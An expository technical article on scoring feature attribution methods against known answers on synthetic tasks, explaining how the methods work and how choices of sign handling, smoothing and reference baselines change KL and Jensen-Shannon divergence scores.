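# Scoring feature attribution methods against known answers on synthetic tasks with Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

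## Feature attribution and the missing right answer

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to a machine learning model's output. The features can be pixels in an image, columns in a loan application or words in a sentence. People compute attributions because a neural network returns a prediction without showing what in the input led to it. Dozens of methods do this, and they often produce different lists for the same prediction. On real data nobody knows which list is right. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks where they know which features matter, run the methods on a model of the task, and compare each method's list with the known one. Some researchers measure the difference with a divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two distributions.

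Attributions matter for AI safety mainly because people can use them to check whether a model relies on the wrong cues, such as an applicant's race. A faulty attribution method can make a biased model look sound. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that practitioners who trust misleading explanations may deploy racially biased models or recommend the wrong treatment to patients.

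### What the methods compute

A classifier that gives film reviews positive scores for praise and negative scores for criticism might score the sentence "A dull but touching film" at 1.5. One possible attribution assigns −1.5 to "dull", 0.5 to "but", 2.5 to "touching" and 0 to the other two words. If a blank sentence scores 0, these numbers add up to the difference between the two sentences' scores, which is 1.5.

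The blank sentence is the baseline, which stands for missing features. Most methods need a baseline because they compare the input with a version in which some or all features are absent, and a network has no built-in way to represent absence. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zero, the average over the data, a random draw from the training set, or something suited to the medium, such as a blurred copy of an image. If the baseline for an image is zero, black pixels count as missing even where the model responds to their blackness.

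In the formulas below, x is the input, b the baseline, f the model's output, d the number of features and eᵢ the estimated attribution of feature i. (The letter g is kept for the true attribution.)

The gradient method takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

eᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early source of the method, used it to highlight the areas of an image that counted towards a given class. The method needs only one backward pass, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes a decisive feature look almost irrelevant.

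Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the same example, integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

DeepLIFT aims at much the same thing in one backward pass:

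eᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · mᵢ

Here mᵢ is a multiplier that DeepLIFT computes layer by layer, much as the chain rule computes a gradient. Its most common rule replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured between the baseline b and the input x. Both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients guarantee that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b).

Occlusion needs no slopes at all. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the change:

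eᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

If removing "dull" raises the score from 1.5 to 3, then "dull" gets an attribution of −1.5. Zeiler and Fergus used this method on images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one part of a picture at a time and watching the classifier's output. The method can underrate redundant words. In "a touching, moving film", either adjective may be enough for a high score, so removing one changes little and both look unimportant.

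Shapley values deal with redundancy by trying every combination. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then, summing over every set S that leaves out feature i,

eᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Equivalently, we can add the words to the blank sentence one at a time, record how much the score changes when word i is added, and average that change over all possible orders. A five-word sentence has 32 subsets, but a thirty-word sentence has more than a billion, so exact computation is impractical for most inputs.

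LIME takes a cheaper route. It generates many variants of the sentence with some words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Write z for a list of ones and zeros that marks which words a variant keeps, and xᶻ for the variant itself. LIME picks the numbers e that minimise, over the sampled variants,

Σ π(z) · (f(xᶻ) − e₀ − Σᵢ eᵢzᵢ)² + a penalty for complexity

where the weight π(z) is larger for variants close to the original. KernelSHAP keeps this regression, drops the penalty, and sets the weight for a variant with k words to

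π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite for the blank and the full sentence, so the method forces the linear model to match the network exactly on those two. With that weighting and all possible variants, the regression returns the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of variants and returns an approximation.

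RISE also masks at random, but it skips the regression. It keeps each feature with probability p, repeats this N times, and computes

eᵢ = (1 / Np) · Σₙ f(xᶻ⁽ⁿ⁾) · zᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

This is roughly the average score of the masked sentences in which feature i was left unmasked. A word with no influence on the classifier receives the average score of all the masked sentences, which need not be zero. A nonzero average is harmless when a benchmark only ranks features, but it matters when the benchmark compares magnitudes.

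Attention weights are a different sort of thing. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines information from different words by giving each a weight:

eᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ measures how well word i matches what the network is looking up at that point. The weights are never negative, they add up to one, and the network computes them anyway, so it is tempting to read them as an attribution. Sarpong and Commey recount the main objection, which is that quite different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction. A transformer also has many sets of these weights, spread over its layers, and somebody must decide which to use or how to combine them.

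If the film classifier added a fixed amount for each word, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values would all return the list given at the start. But in a real classifier, the contribution of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and the methods handle such interactions differently.

### Why evaluation is hard

The differences are large in practice. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) to models trained on four datasets. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the eleven top-ranked words from each method. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of these words held the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which segments mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies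 of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the raw importance values from different methods were not comparable, and looked only at ranks and signs. Any score based on magnitudes, including a divergence, therefore has to put the lists on a common scale first.

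*GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement between methods to how they treat interactions between features and how they treat features that are correlated in the data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, adds that a single method can give different attributions when the user changes the baseline or another setting. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that when an attribution looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a quirk of the data, the network or the method.

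Using people's markings of the important words as the answer key would test an attribution's plausibility, meaning how sensible it looks to a person, rather than its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what the model computes. Suppose that in the training reviews people who wrote "film" were kinder than people who wrote "movie", and the classifier learned this. A faithful attribution would give weight to "film", but human annotators would highlight "touching", so the faithful method would score lower for exposing the kind of flaw the user hoped to find. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the same distinction in an online catalogue of evaluation measures, cautioning that models may learn spurious correlations and may also find valid grounds that no annotator thought of.

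Deletion tests avoid human judgment. The tester removes features in order of their attribution, most important first, and measures how quickly the output changes. In a typical example, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that across 30 sales series, masking time points in attribution order moved the forecast much faster than masking them in random order, and that the result held over five random seeds. This is good evidence that the attributions carried some information about the model, but weaker evidence that they were correct, since even a partly wrong ranking can beat a random one.

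A deeper problem is that deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Take "touching" out of the example and the model receives "A dull but film". If the score drops, either the missing word or the broken sentence may be responsible. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain): delete the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what is left, and see how much accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than random on this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that this result was misleading, because the retrained model can learn from whatever information remains. In the film review, a model can still guess from "dull but" that praise followed. ROAR also deletes features with the highest signed score first, so it leaves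 in those with strongly negative attributions, which are often informative. Cai and colleagues instead keep the top-ranked features, delete the rest, and fine-tune the existing model, or only its final layer in their fastest version. This seems a real improvement, though the score still comes from a model that differs somewhat from the one being explained.

Researchers continue to propose other repairs, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several. One is ROAD, whose designers found that the shape of the deleted region can give away the class, so the method fills the region with estimated values. But the test may still give high scores for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that an altered image can score highly through a different internal route from the original image's, and that even blank black images can produce high confidence.

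The deletion test also favors some methods over others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that if the test is scored by the change in probability, a method that zeroes features and records that change should, in theory, score best. Cai and colleagues add that the comparison is biased unless the replacement value in the test matches the baseline of the method being tested. Unfamiliar inputs also make it possible to hide a model's behavior from attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the attributions did not reveal the discrimination.

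### Synthetic tasks as an answer key

Cai and colleagues call this a paradox: judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. A synthetic task, whose data come from a rule that the researcher wrote, is meant to avoid this problem. Suppose a program generates random strings of ten words and labels a string positive exactly when it contains "touching". The researcher then has a ground-truth attribution g, with all the weight on "touching", and can compare any method's attribution e with it. The program can also generate training strings with gaps in them, so that masked inputs resemble the data the model was trained on.

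*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen such benchmarks for images alone, which together test 32 explanation methods, and reports a worrying lack of consensus. One of the sixteen, from the same group, specifies an importance value for every pixel and treats both the known and the estimated maps as probability distributions, which makes it possible to compare them with a divergence.

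The score then depends on g, and researchers disagree about where g should come from. Many benchmarks derive it from the rule that generated the data. This relies on the assumption, which DFKI calls central, that a model with accurate predictions has learned the intended rule. But if "deeply" preceded "touching" in every string, a network could ignore "touching" and still make no mistakes. Some researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they know what it computes. Others measure g on a trained network by changing one component of the input at a time and recording the effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey doubt that there is a unique answer. They consider the question of which of two attributions is correct usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent.

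## Computing the divergence from the true attribution

Once a researcher has settled on a true attribution g, scoring a method against it takes only a few lines of code, but several choices made in those lines can change which method scores best.

A small task is enough to show this. A program generates strings of four tokens, each of them 0 or 1, and labels a string positive if exactly one of the first two tokens is 1. This rule is XOR, short for "exclusive or". The last two tokens have no effect on the label. The rule treats the first two alike, and neither determines the label by itself, so the researcher gives each of them half the importance: g = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). To score a method, the researcher then

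1. runs the method on a string and collects its raw scores, say (1.2, −1.2, 0.3, 0.3);
2. removes the signs, often by taking absolute values, which gives (1.2, 1.2, 0.3, 0.3);
3. divides by the total, 3, to get e = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1);
4. adds a smoothing constant, a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁰, to every entry so that none is exactly zero;
5. computes the divergence between g and e, which for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0.223; and
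6. repeats this for every test string and averages the results.

From here on, e stands for the rescaled attribution, not the raw scores. If g has negative entries or doesn't sum to one, the researcher has to convert it to a probability distribution too.

### From raw scores to a distribution

Divergences compare probability distributions, so both lists must be non-negative and sum to one. An attribution that meets these conditions is called an attribution distribution, but its values are shares of the total importance, not probabilities of events. The 0.4 for the first token means that the token has 40% of the total importance. Without the conversion, the KL formula can give invalid results. The raw scores (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, would give −0.693, which looks better than the 0 that a perfect attribution receives.

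Dividing by the total discards the overall size of the attribution. Raw scores of (12, −12, 3, 3) lead to the same e as the scores above, so a method that overstates every contribution tenfold receives no penalty. The score also doesn't measure whether the contributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the property that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT guarantee. Some of this loss is intentional, since the raw values of different methods are often on different scales. It is harder to justify when the total is close to zero, because the division then makes noise look like a confident attribution. On the string 0000 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion return zero for every token, so the division is undefined. The researcher must either leave the string out or add the smoothing constant before dividing, which turns an all-zero attribution into a uniform one.

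The treatment of signs matters more. Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The correct attribution is (1, −1). There are three common ways to make it non-negative, and each loses something different:

- **Absolute values** turn it into (0.5, 0.5). A method that gets the second sign wrong and returns (1, 1) ends up with the same distribution and a perfect score.
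- **Clipping** sets negative entries to zero, which leaves (1, 0). The second feature has now vanished from the answer key, so a method that overlooks x₂ entirely gets a perfect score. The method with the sign error does lose points this time.
- **Softmax**, the exponential formula behind attention weights, gives (0.88, 0.12), as if x₂ mattered far less than x₁. The result also depends on scale: if the model's output were five times as large, softmax would give (0.99995, 0.00005), although the relative importance of the two features would be the same.

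In the XOR task, clipping can set every score in an attribution to 0. On the string 1100, the correct output is 0, and replacing either of the first two tokens with 0 raises it to 1. Occlusion therefore returns (−1, −1, 0, 0). Taking absolute values makes this match g exactly, while clipping turns it into (0, 0, 0, 0).

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019) use another variant in *ACE*, which explains why a security monitor gave some activity a high anomaly score. They only want features that raise the score, so they pass each contribution r through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(r)), before dividing by the total. Softplus only approximately sets negative contributions to 0, although they describe it as forcing them to 0. A contribution of −1 becomes 0.31, and a contribution of 0 becomes 0.69, so a feature that did nothing still receives a share. This was a problem for their binary data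 on Android malware, so they recoded every 0 as −1 because a feature with value 0 would otherwise have received a constant contribution.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compare heat maps from image classifiers with records of where people looked. They clip negative values, subtract the smallest value from every pixel, divide by the range, and rescale the result to sum to one. They acknowledge that clipping discards evidence against the predicted class, but justify it because human gaze has no negative values to compare with. That reason doesn't apply to synthetic tasks, where the researcher can usually work out the correct signs. Subtracting the minimum can also hide errors. It would turn the attribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), removing the weight wrongly given to the last two features.

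Keeping the signs rules out a divergence, because the normalized scores can be negative and a negative number has no logarithm. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which attributes a model's behavior to its synthetic training tasks instead of its input features, divides each score by the sum of absolute values and keeps its sign.

### The two divergences

KL divergence from the true attribution to the estimated one is

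KL(g‖e) = Σᵢ gᵢ log(gᵢ / eᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if e equals g and positive otherwise. Each term compares the true and estimated shares of one feature, weighted by the true share. By convention, a feature with gᵢ = 0 contributes nothing, so weight on irrelevant features raises KL only because it leaves less for the relevant ones. How that weight is spread among the irrelevant features doesn't affect KL, so (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) both have a KL of 0.223. But if a relevant feature has an estimated share of zero, KL is infinite, however good the rest of the attribution is.

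Swapping the arguments gives a different quantity:

KL(e‖g) = Σᵢ eᵢ log(eᵢ / gᵢ)

The reversed version, with g second, is infinite whenever the method gives any weight to a feature with no true importance. Synthetic tasks usually include such features on purpose, and few methods give all of them exactly zero weight. Without smoothing, the reversed version would be infinite for almost every method, which is a good practical reason to put g first.

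Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. With m = (g + e)/2,

JS(g, e) = ½ KL(g‖m) + ½ KL(e‖m)

Swapping g and e doesn't change JS. JS is also always finite, so it needs no smoothing constant. The midpoint mᵢ is at least half of gᵢ and at least half of eᵢ, so neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, and JS can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693. It reaches that value when no feature has nonzero weight in both distributions.

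JS values from different papers are not always comparable. Stefani and colleagues use base-two logarithms, which make the maximum 1, and report one minus the divergence, so higher values are better. *Trading Off Scalability, Privacy, and Performance in Data Synthesis* (2023) leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles every value. Some software, including the widely used SciPy library, returns the square root. A divergence of 0.177 under the definition above becomes 0.256 with base-two logarithms, 0.355 without the factor of one half, and 0.421 as a square root.

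### Four attributions compared

We can compare four possible attributions for the XOR task. A puts a fifth of its weight on the irrelevant tokens and the rest on the two relevant ones. B puts nearly all its weight on the first token and none on the irrelevant ones. C is uniform, so it carries no information about the string. D puts all its weight on the first token.

| Attribution | e | KL(g‖e) | KL(e‖g) | JS |
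|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.223 | infinite | 0.075 |
| B | (0.98, 0.02, 0, 0) | 1.273 | 0.595 | 0.177 |
| C | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| D | (1, 0, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |

For B, the KL calculation is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.02) = −0.336 + 1.609 = 1.273

Nearly all of the score comes from the second token, whose true share is 25 times its estimated share. For JS, the midpoint is (0.74, 0.26, 0, 0). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.131 for g and 0.224 for B, so the JS divergence is half their sum, 0.177.

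A ranks first under both KL(g‖e) and JS, but the uniform attribution beats B under KL and loses to it under JS. This is mainly because B's near-zero share for a relevant token dominates its KL score, while JS compares that token's true share of 0.5 with the midpoint of 0.26, a ratio of less than 2. JS also directly counts the half of C's weight that falls on irrelevant tokens, which KL doesn't. C and D tie under JS because C spreads its weight evenly over twice as many tokens as g, and g spreads its weight over twice as many as D. JS is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of the two distributions is more concentrated.

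D may look contrived, but standard methods produce it. Take the string 1000 and a baseline of zero. The second token already equals its baseline value, so removing it changes nothing. For a network that computes XOR correctly, occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values all return (1, 0, 0, 0), and all four get an infinite KL score. RISE, whose scores for irrelevant features need not be zero, does better for a poor reason. If it keeps each token with probability one half, its raw scores on this string average (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). After rescaling this becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), with a KL of 0.570. RISE found nothing special about the second token either. It simply gave some weight to everything. (One could also object that the second token doesn't deserve half the importance in this string, but that is an objection to g.)

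### Zeros and the smoothing constant

In practice researchers add a smoothing constant ε to the estimated shares, which makes every KL score finite. For D, the score is then very nearly

KL(g‖e) ≈ ½ log(1/ε) − log 2

With ε = 10⁻⁶ the divergence is about 6.2, and with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it is about 10.8. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds about 1.15. The attribution is the same in each case, so the penalty differs only because of the researcher's choice of ε.

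This problem also affects the average over inputs. A method that matches g perfectly on 90% of strings and returns D on the other 10% has a mean KL of 0.62 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1.08 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The uniform attribution, which ignores the input, scores 0.693 on every string, so the method beats it with the first ε but loses to it with the second. Under JS, the same method averages 0.022, well below the uniform attribution's 0.216.

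A larger smoothing constant can distort the attribution when there are many features. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 features, so a constant of 10⁻⁶ adds a total of 0.066 to an attribution that sums to one, which is tolerable. A constant of 10⁻⁴ would add 6.6. After rescaling, about 87% of the distribution would then be uniform, and most methods would look alike. A published KL score should therefore come with its smoothing constant, and ideally with the share of inputs on which the method gave a relevant feature no weight.

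The constant can also enter the formula in more than one place. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a study of how to score predictions of where people look in a picture, uses a version that in the present notation is

Σᵢ gᵢ log(ε + gᵢ / (ε + eᵢ))

The inner constant prevents division by zero, and the outer one avoids taking the logarithm of zero where gᵢ = 0. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses the same formula to score attributions.

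### The uniform attribution as a reference

A KL score of 1.5 means little on its own. It helps to know what a method would score if it ignored the model and gave every feature the same share. For d features this is

KL(g‖uniform) = log d − H(g)

where H(g) = −Σᵢ gᵢ log gᵢ is the entropy of g, a measure of how spread out it is. If the true importance is spread evenly over k of the d features, the expression reduces to log(d/k). The reference score is then 0.693 for the XOR task, 2.303 for a ten-word string in which only "touching" matters, and 4.605 for an image in which 1% of the pixels matter. A score of 1.5 would be worse than useless on the first task and quite good on the last.

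JS also needs a reference, even though it has a fixed maximum of 0.693. On the same three tasks, the uniform attribution has a JS of 0.216, 0.526 and 0.665. A method with a JS of 0.5 on the image task is well below the maximum, but only about a quarter lower than the uniform attribution's 0.665.

Leaving out the uniform attribution as a reference can hide the fact that some methods score worse than it does. In one test by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, the data have three features, so the uniform attribution cannot score more than log 3, or 1.099. If the scores use natural logarithms and attributions that sum to one, five of the six methods do worse than this on average, with mean KLs from 1.204 to 3.806. The results table has no row for the uniform attribution, so readers have to work out the comparison themselves.

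Comparing methods with random attributions is not an adequate substitute for comparing them with the uniform attribution, because random attributions have a higher KL on average. In the XOR task, if every way of dividing the weight among the four tokens is equally likely, the average KL is 1.140, compared with 0.693 for the uniform attribution. The same holds in general when the random attributions average out to uniform, because KL rises steeply as a relevant feature's share falls towards zero. A method could therefore score much better than random attributions and still score worse than the uniform attribution, which is the same for every input.

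The KL divergence between an estimated attribution and the uniform distribution measures how concentrated the attribution is, not whether it is correct. In the XOR task, D is as far from uniform as an attribution can be, yet it misses one of the two relevant tokens. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues plot this divergence for each method on anomalies they created by altering a single feature. A variant of their method, ACE-KL, includes a term that rewards this divergence, but it was less accurate than the plain version when they altered five features at once.

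### Where the practice came from

Researchers who study human gaze compared maps with divergences before attribution researchers did. They record where people look in a picture, smooth the recorded points into a map, and check how closely a computer's prediction matches it. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* describes KL as the information lost when the predicted map stands in for the recorded one, and names its formula KL-Judd because several incompatible versions were in use. Divergences suit this problem because a gaze map estimates the probability that a viewer will look at a given spot. An attribution distribution has the same form but does not estimate a probability in this way, which is one reason there is no obvious choice of rescaling.

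Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018) extend the use of KL from gaze to attribution in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*. They cite earlier work by Itti and Baldi in choosing KL to compare distributions of attention, and they use it to train a network rather than to grade one. The network gives each input feature its own small subnetwork and an attention weight aᵢ. During training, auxiliary predictors estimate how much the prediction error grows without the information from feature i. Dividing each increase by the sum of all increases gives a target share ωᵢ, and the training loss includes the average of KL(ω‖a) over the training samples. This average is zero only when the attention weights match the targets exactly. Schwab and colleagues also compute it on held-out data to indicate how far to trust the network's attributions on new inputs.

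Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, extended the method to models that already exist. They remove each feature from an input, for example by setting it to zero, and record how much the model's error increases. Each feature's share is its increase divided by the sum of all the increases. A second network learns to predict these shares, again with KL as its loss, and can then explain a new prediction without any removals. However, the shares only fall between 0 and 1 if no removal makes the model more accurate. With increases of 0.3 and −0.1, the shares would be 1.5 and −0.5, and KL would be undefined. To compare their method with others, they used a deletion test instead of KL, masking the top 10% of pixels in images of handwritten digits and the top 30% in photographs.

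In both papers the targets come from removing features, so the second network in *CXPlain* can at best learn to reproduce the results of removal. A low loss is good evidence that it has done so, but not independent evidence that removal gives the right attributions.

Zhang and colleagues, also in 2019, used KL to grade attributions against known causes. They took artificial logs of employees' computer use, with twelve features such as the number of web uploads in a six-hour period, and created anomalies by raising the values of five randomly chosen features. In the two examples they show, their method had a much lower KL from the true contributions than LIME or an attribution based on the monitor's own reconstruction errors, but two examples are weak evidence for ranking the methods. They also tested three anomalies that came with the dataset, each with a single responsible feature. In such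 cases the formula reduces to −log eₖ, so the score depends only on the attribution to the responsible feature k. A uniform attribution over twelve features would have scored 2.485.

For images, *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) drew on a review of ways to compare saliency maps and chose KL and earth mover's distance. The latter also accounts for how far apart the pixels are.

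Researchers have mostly used JS divergence for other purposes. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used it to measure how closely attention weights agree with other attribution methods. They rescaled gradients and integrated gradients into distributions over the input words and computed the JS divergence of each from the attention weights. They then repeated this for a modified network trained to keep its internal states distinct from word to word. Across their datasets, the divergence between attention and gradients was on average 17% lower in the modified network.

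Some of these datasets were synthetic. The bAbI tasks consist of short stories, such as one in which Sandra goes to the garden, followed by questions like "Where is Sandra?" On the simplest of these tasks, the modification reduced the divergence between attention and gradients from 0.33 to 0.21. Because a program generated the stories, a researcher could have derived a true attribution from the sentence that contains the answer. Mohankumar and colleagues instead compared attention with gradients, which could agree even if both were wrong.

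Other uses of JS also lack a known answer, or concern something other than attributions. Stefani and colleagues use it to compare heat maps with human gaze, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses it to pick out images on which two models have very different attribution maps. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) evaluates attribution methods on synthetic data, but uses JS only to check that the data resemble a real dataset. Very few studies seem to use JS to score attributions against a known answer on a synthetic task, and the studies described here that score against a known answer with a divergence all use KL. The case for using JS this way therefore rests mostly on its mathematical properties.

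### Divergences between a model's outputs

Papers on attribution also use KL and JS divergence to compute attributions, by comparing the model's output probabilities with and without some part of the input. These probabilities already form distributions, so they need no rescaling. The divergence is the attribution for the missing part, and a large value means that the part was important. When the divergence is instead used to score an attribution against the true one, a large value means that the attribution was wrong.

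Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use JS divergence to compute attributions for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. For each sentence in the documents, they compute the JS divergence between the model's predictions with and without that sentence at each token of the answer, then add up the results. The sentence with the highest total counts as the most important. They chose JS partly because it is symmetric and bounded. They evaluate the method by its accuracy, measured as how often the top sentence is the one that the dataset lists as correct.

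KL can also be used for this. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) masks one token in a chain of reasoning and computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions of the final answer before and after masking. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters an image to measure how much each word in a model's response depends on it, and uses these measurements in training. It tried both divergences and found little difference, with the trained models averaging 57.5 with KL and 56.9 with JS.

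A researcher could combine the two uses by computing importances from the model's outputs with JS, rescaling them to sum to one, and measuring their KL divergence from g. A paper that does this needs to make clear which divergence each mention refers to.

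## The view that the data-generating rule supplies the true attribution

A data-based ground truth is a true attribution that the researcher derives from the rule that generated the data, as in the task where "touching" alone decides the label.

### The case for the rule

The researcher knows the rule exactly because they wrote it. The same g can be used for every model trained on the task, from a linear regression to a deep network, because nobody has to look inside the model. The researcher can also change one source of difficulty at a time, such as the amount of noise or the correlation between two features, and see which methods start to fail. Real datasets differ in many respects at once, so a failure there is hard to trace to its cause.

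A further argument starts from what people want attributions for. They hope to catch models that rely on misleading cues, to discover new relationships in data, or to learn what they could change to get a different outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a highlighted feature serves these purposes only if it has some link to the target, the quantity the model predicts. They call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has it if

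eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. A method that highlights age may lead researchers to look for a link between age and the disease that doesn't exist. Age is a suppressor variable here because it is unrelated to the target, but the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

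### A feature that only cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The signal z is either −1 or 1, and d is noise that has nothing to do with z:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d, y = z

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z perfectly. A model that uses only x₁ is less accurate because of the noise, and one that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess.

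Only x₁ has any association with the target, so the data-based ground truth is g = (1, 0). The model's weights are 1 and −1, which become e = (0.5, 0.5) after taking absolute values and rescaling. The divergence is

KL(g‖e) = 1 · log(1/0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.693

and the JS divergence is 0.216. A method that reports the weights exactly has described the model perfectly, but it gets the same score as a uniform attribution that ignores the model. If the researcher instead took g from the weights, the attribution (1, 0) would be the wrong one, with an infinite KL.

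Methods that explain single predictions can do even worse. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns an attribution of x₁ to the first feature and −x₂ to the second. When z = 1 and d = 0.5, the attributions are (1.5, −0.5), which rescale to (0.75, 0.25) and give a KL of 0.288. When z = 1 and d = −1, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, so the second feature gets all the weight and KL is infinite. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and on the second input the model's output of 1 comes entirely from −x₂.

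In a more general version, both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear model are then proportional to 1 and −c·s₁/s₂, so an exact report of them has a divergence of

KL(g‖e) = log(1 + |c| · s₁/s₂)

The KL divergence has no upper limit. If x₁ contains nine times as much of the same noise as x₂, the best model is x₁ − 9x₂, and the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.303.

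Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of methods and found that most of the methods give x₂ some importance whenever c is not zero. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same for LIME, SHAP (a family of Shapley approximations that includes KernelSHAP) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Deletion tests also make a method that highlights x₂ look faithful, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse.

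One method that passes is Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output. It gives x₂ exactly zero because x₂ is unrelated to z, so its KL divergence is 0. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions, such as PatternLocal, extend Pattern to nonlinear models and improve results on benchmarks with nonlinear data.

Whether the model "uses" x₂ is hard to settle. If the noise d changes in the real world, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues apply this point to hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex in order to remove its influence from another feature. Someone who took that weight as proof of discrimination would conclude the opposite of what is true. But if the sensor for x₂ fails and reads zero, the output becomes z + d, and an engineer who had relied on the attribution (1, 0) would not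 have expected the change. The attribution (1, 0) is therefore the better answer for finding out what in the world is related to the target, but a bad one for predicting how the model will behave when an input goes wrong.

The statistical association property, which gives no credit to a feature that has no association with the label, also handles interactions poorly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that measuring each feature's association separately gives no importance to features that matter only jointly. In the XOR task, the label is positive half the time whatever the first token is, and the same is true of the second. Read strictly, the property would give no credit to any of the four tokens, which leaves no distribution to compare attributions with.

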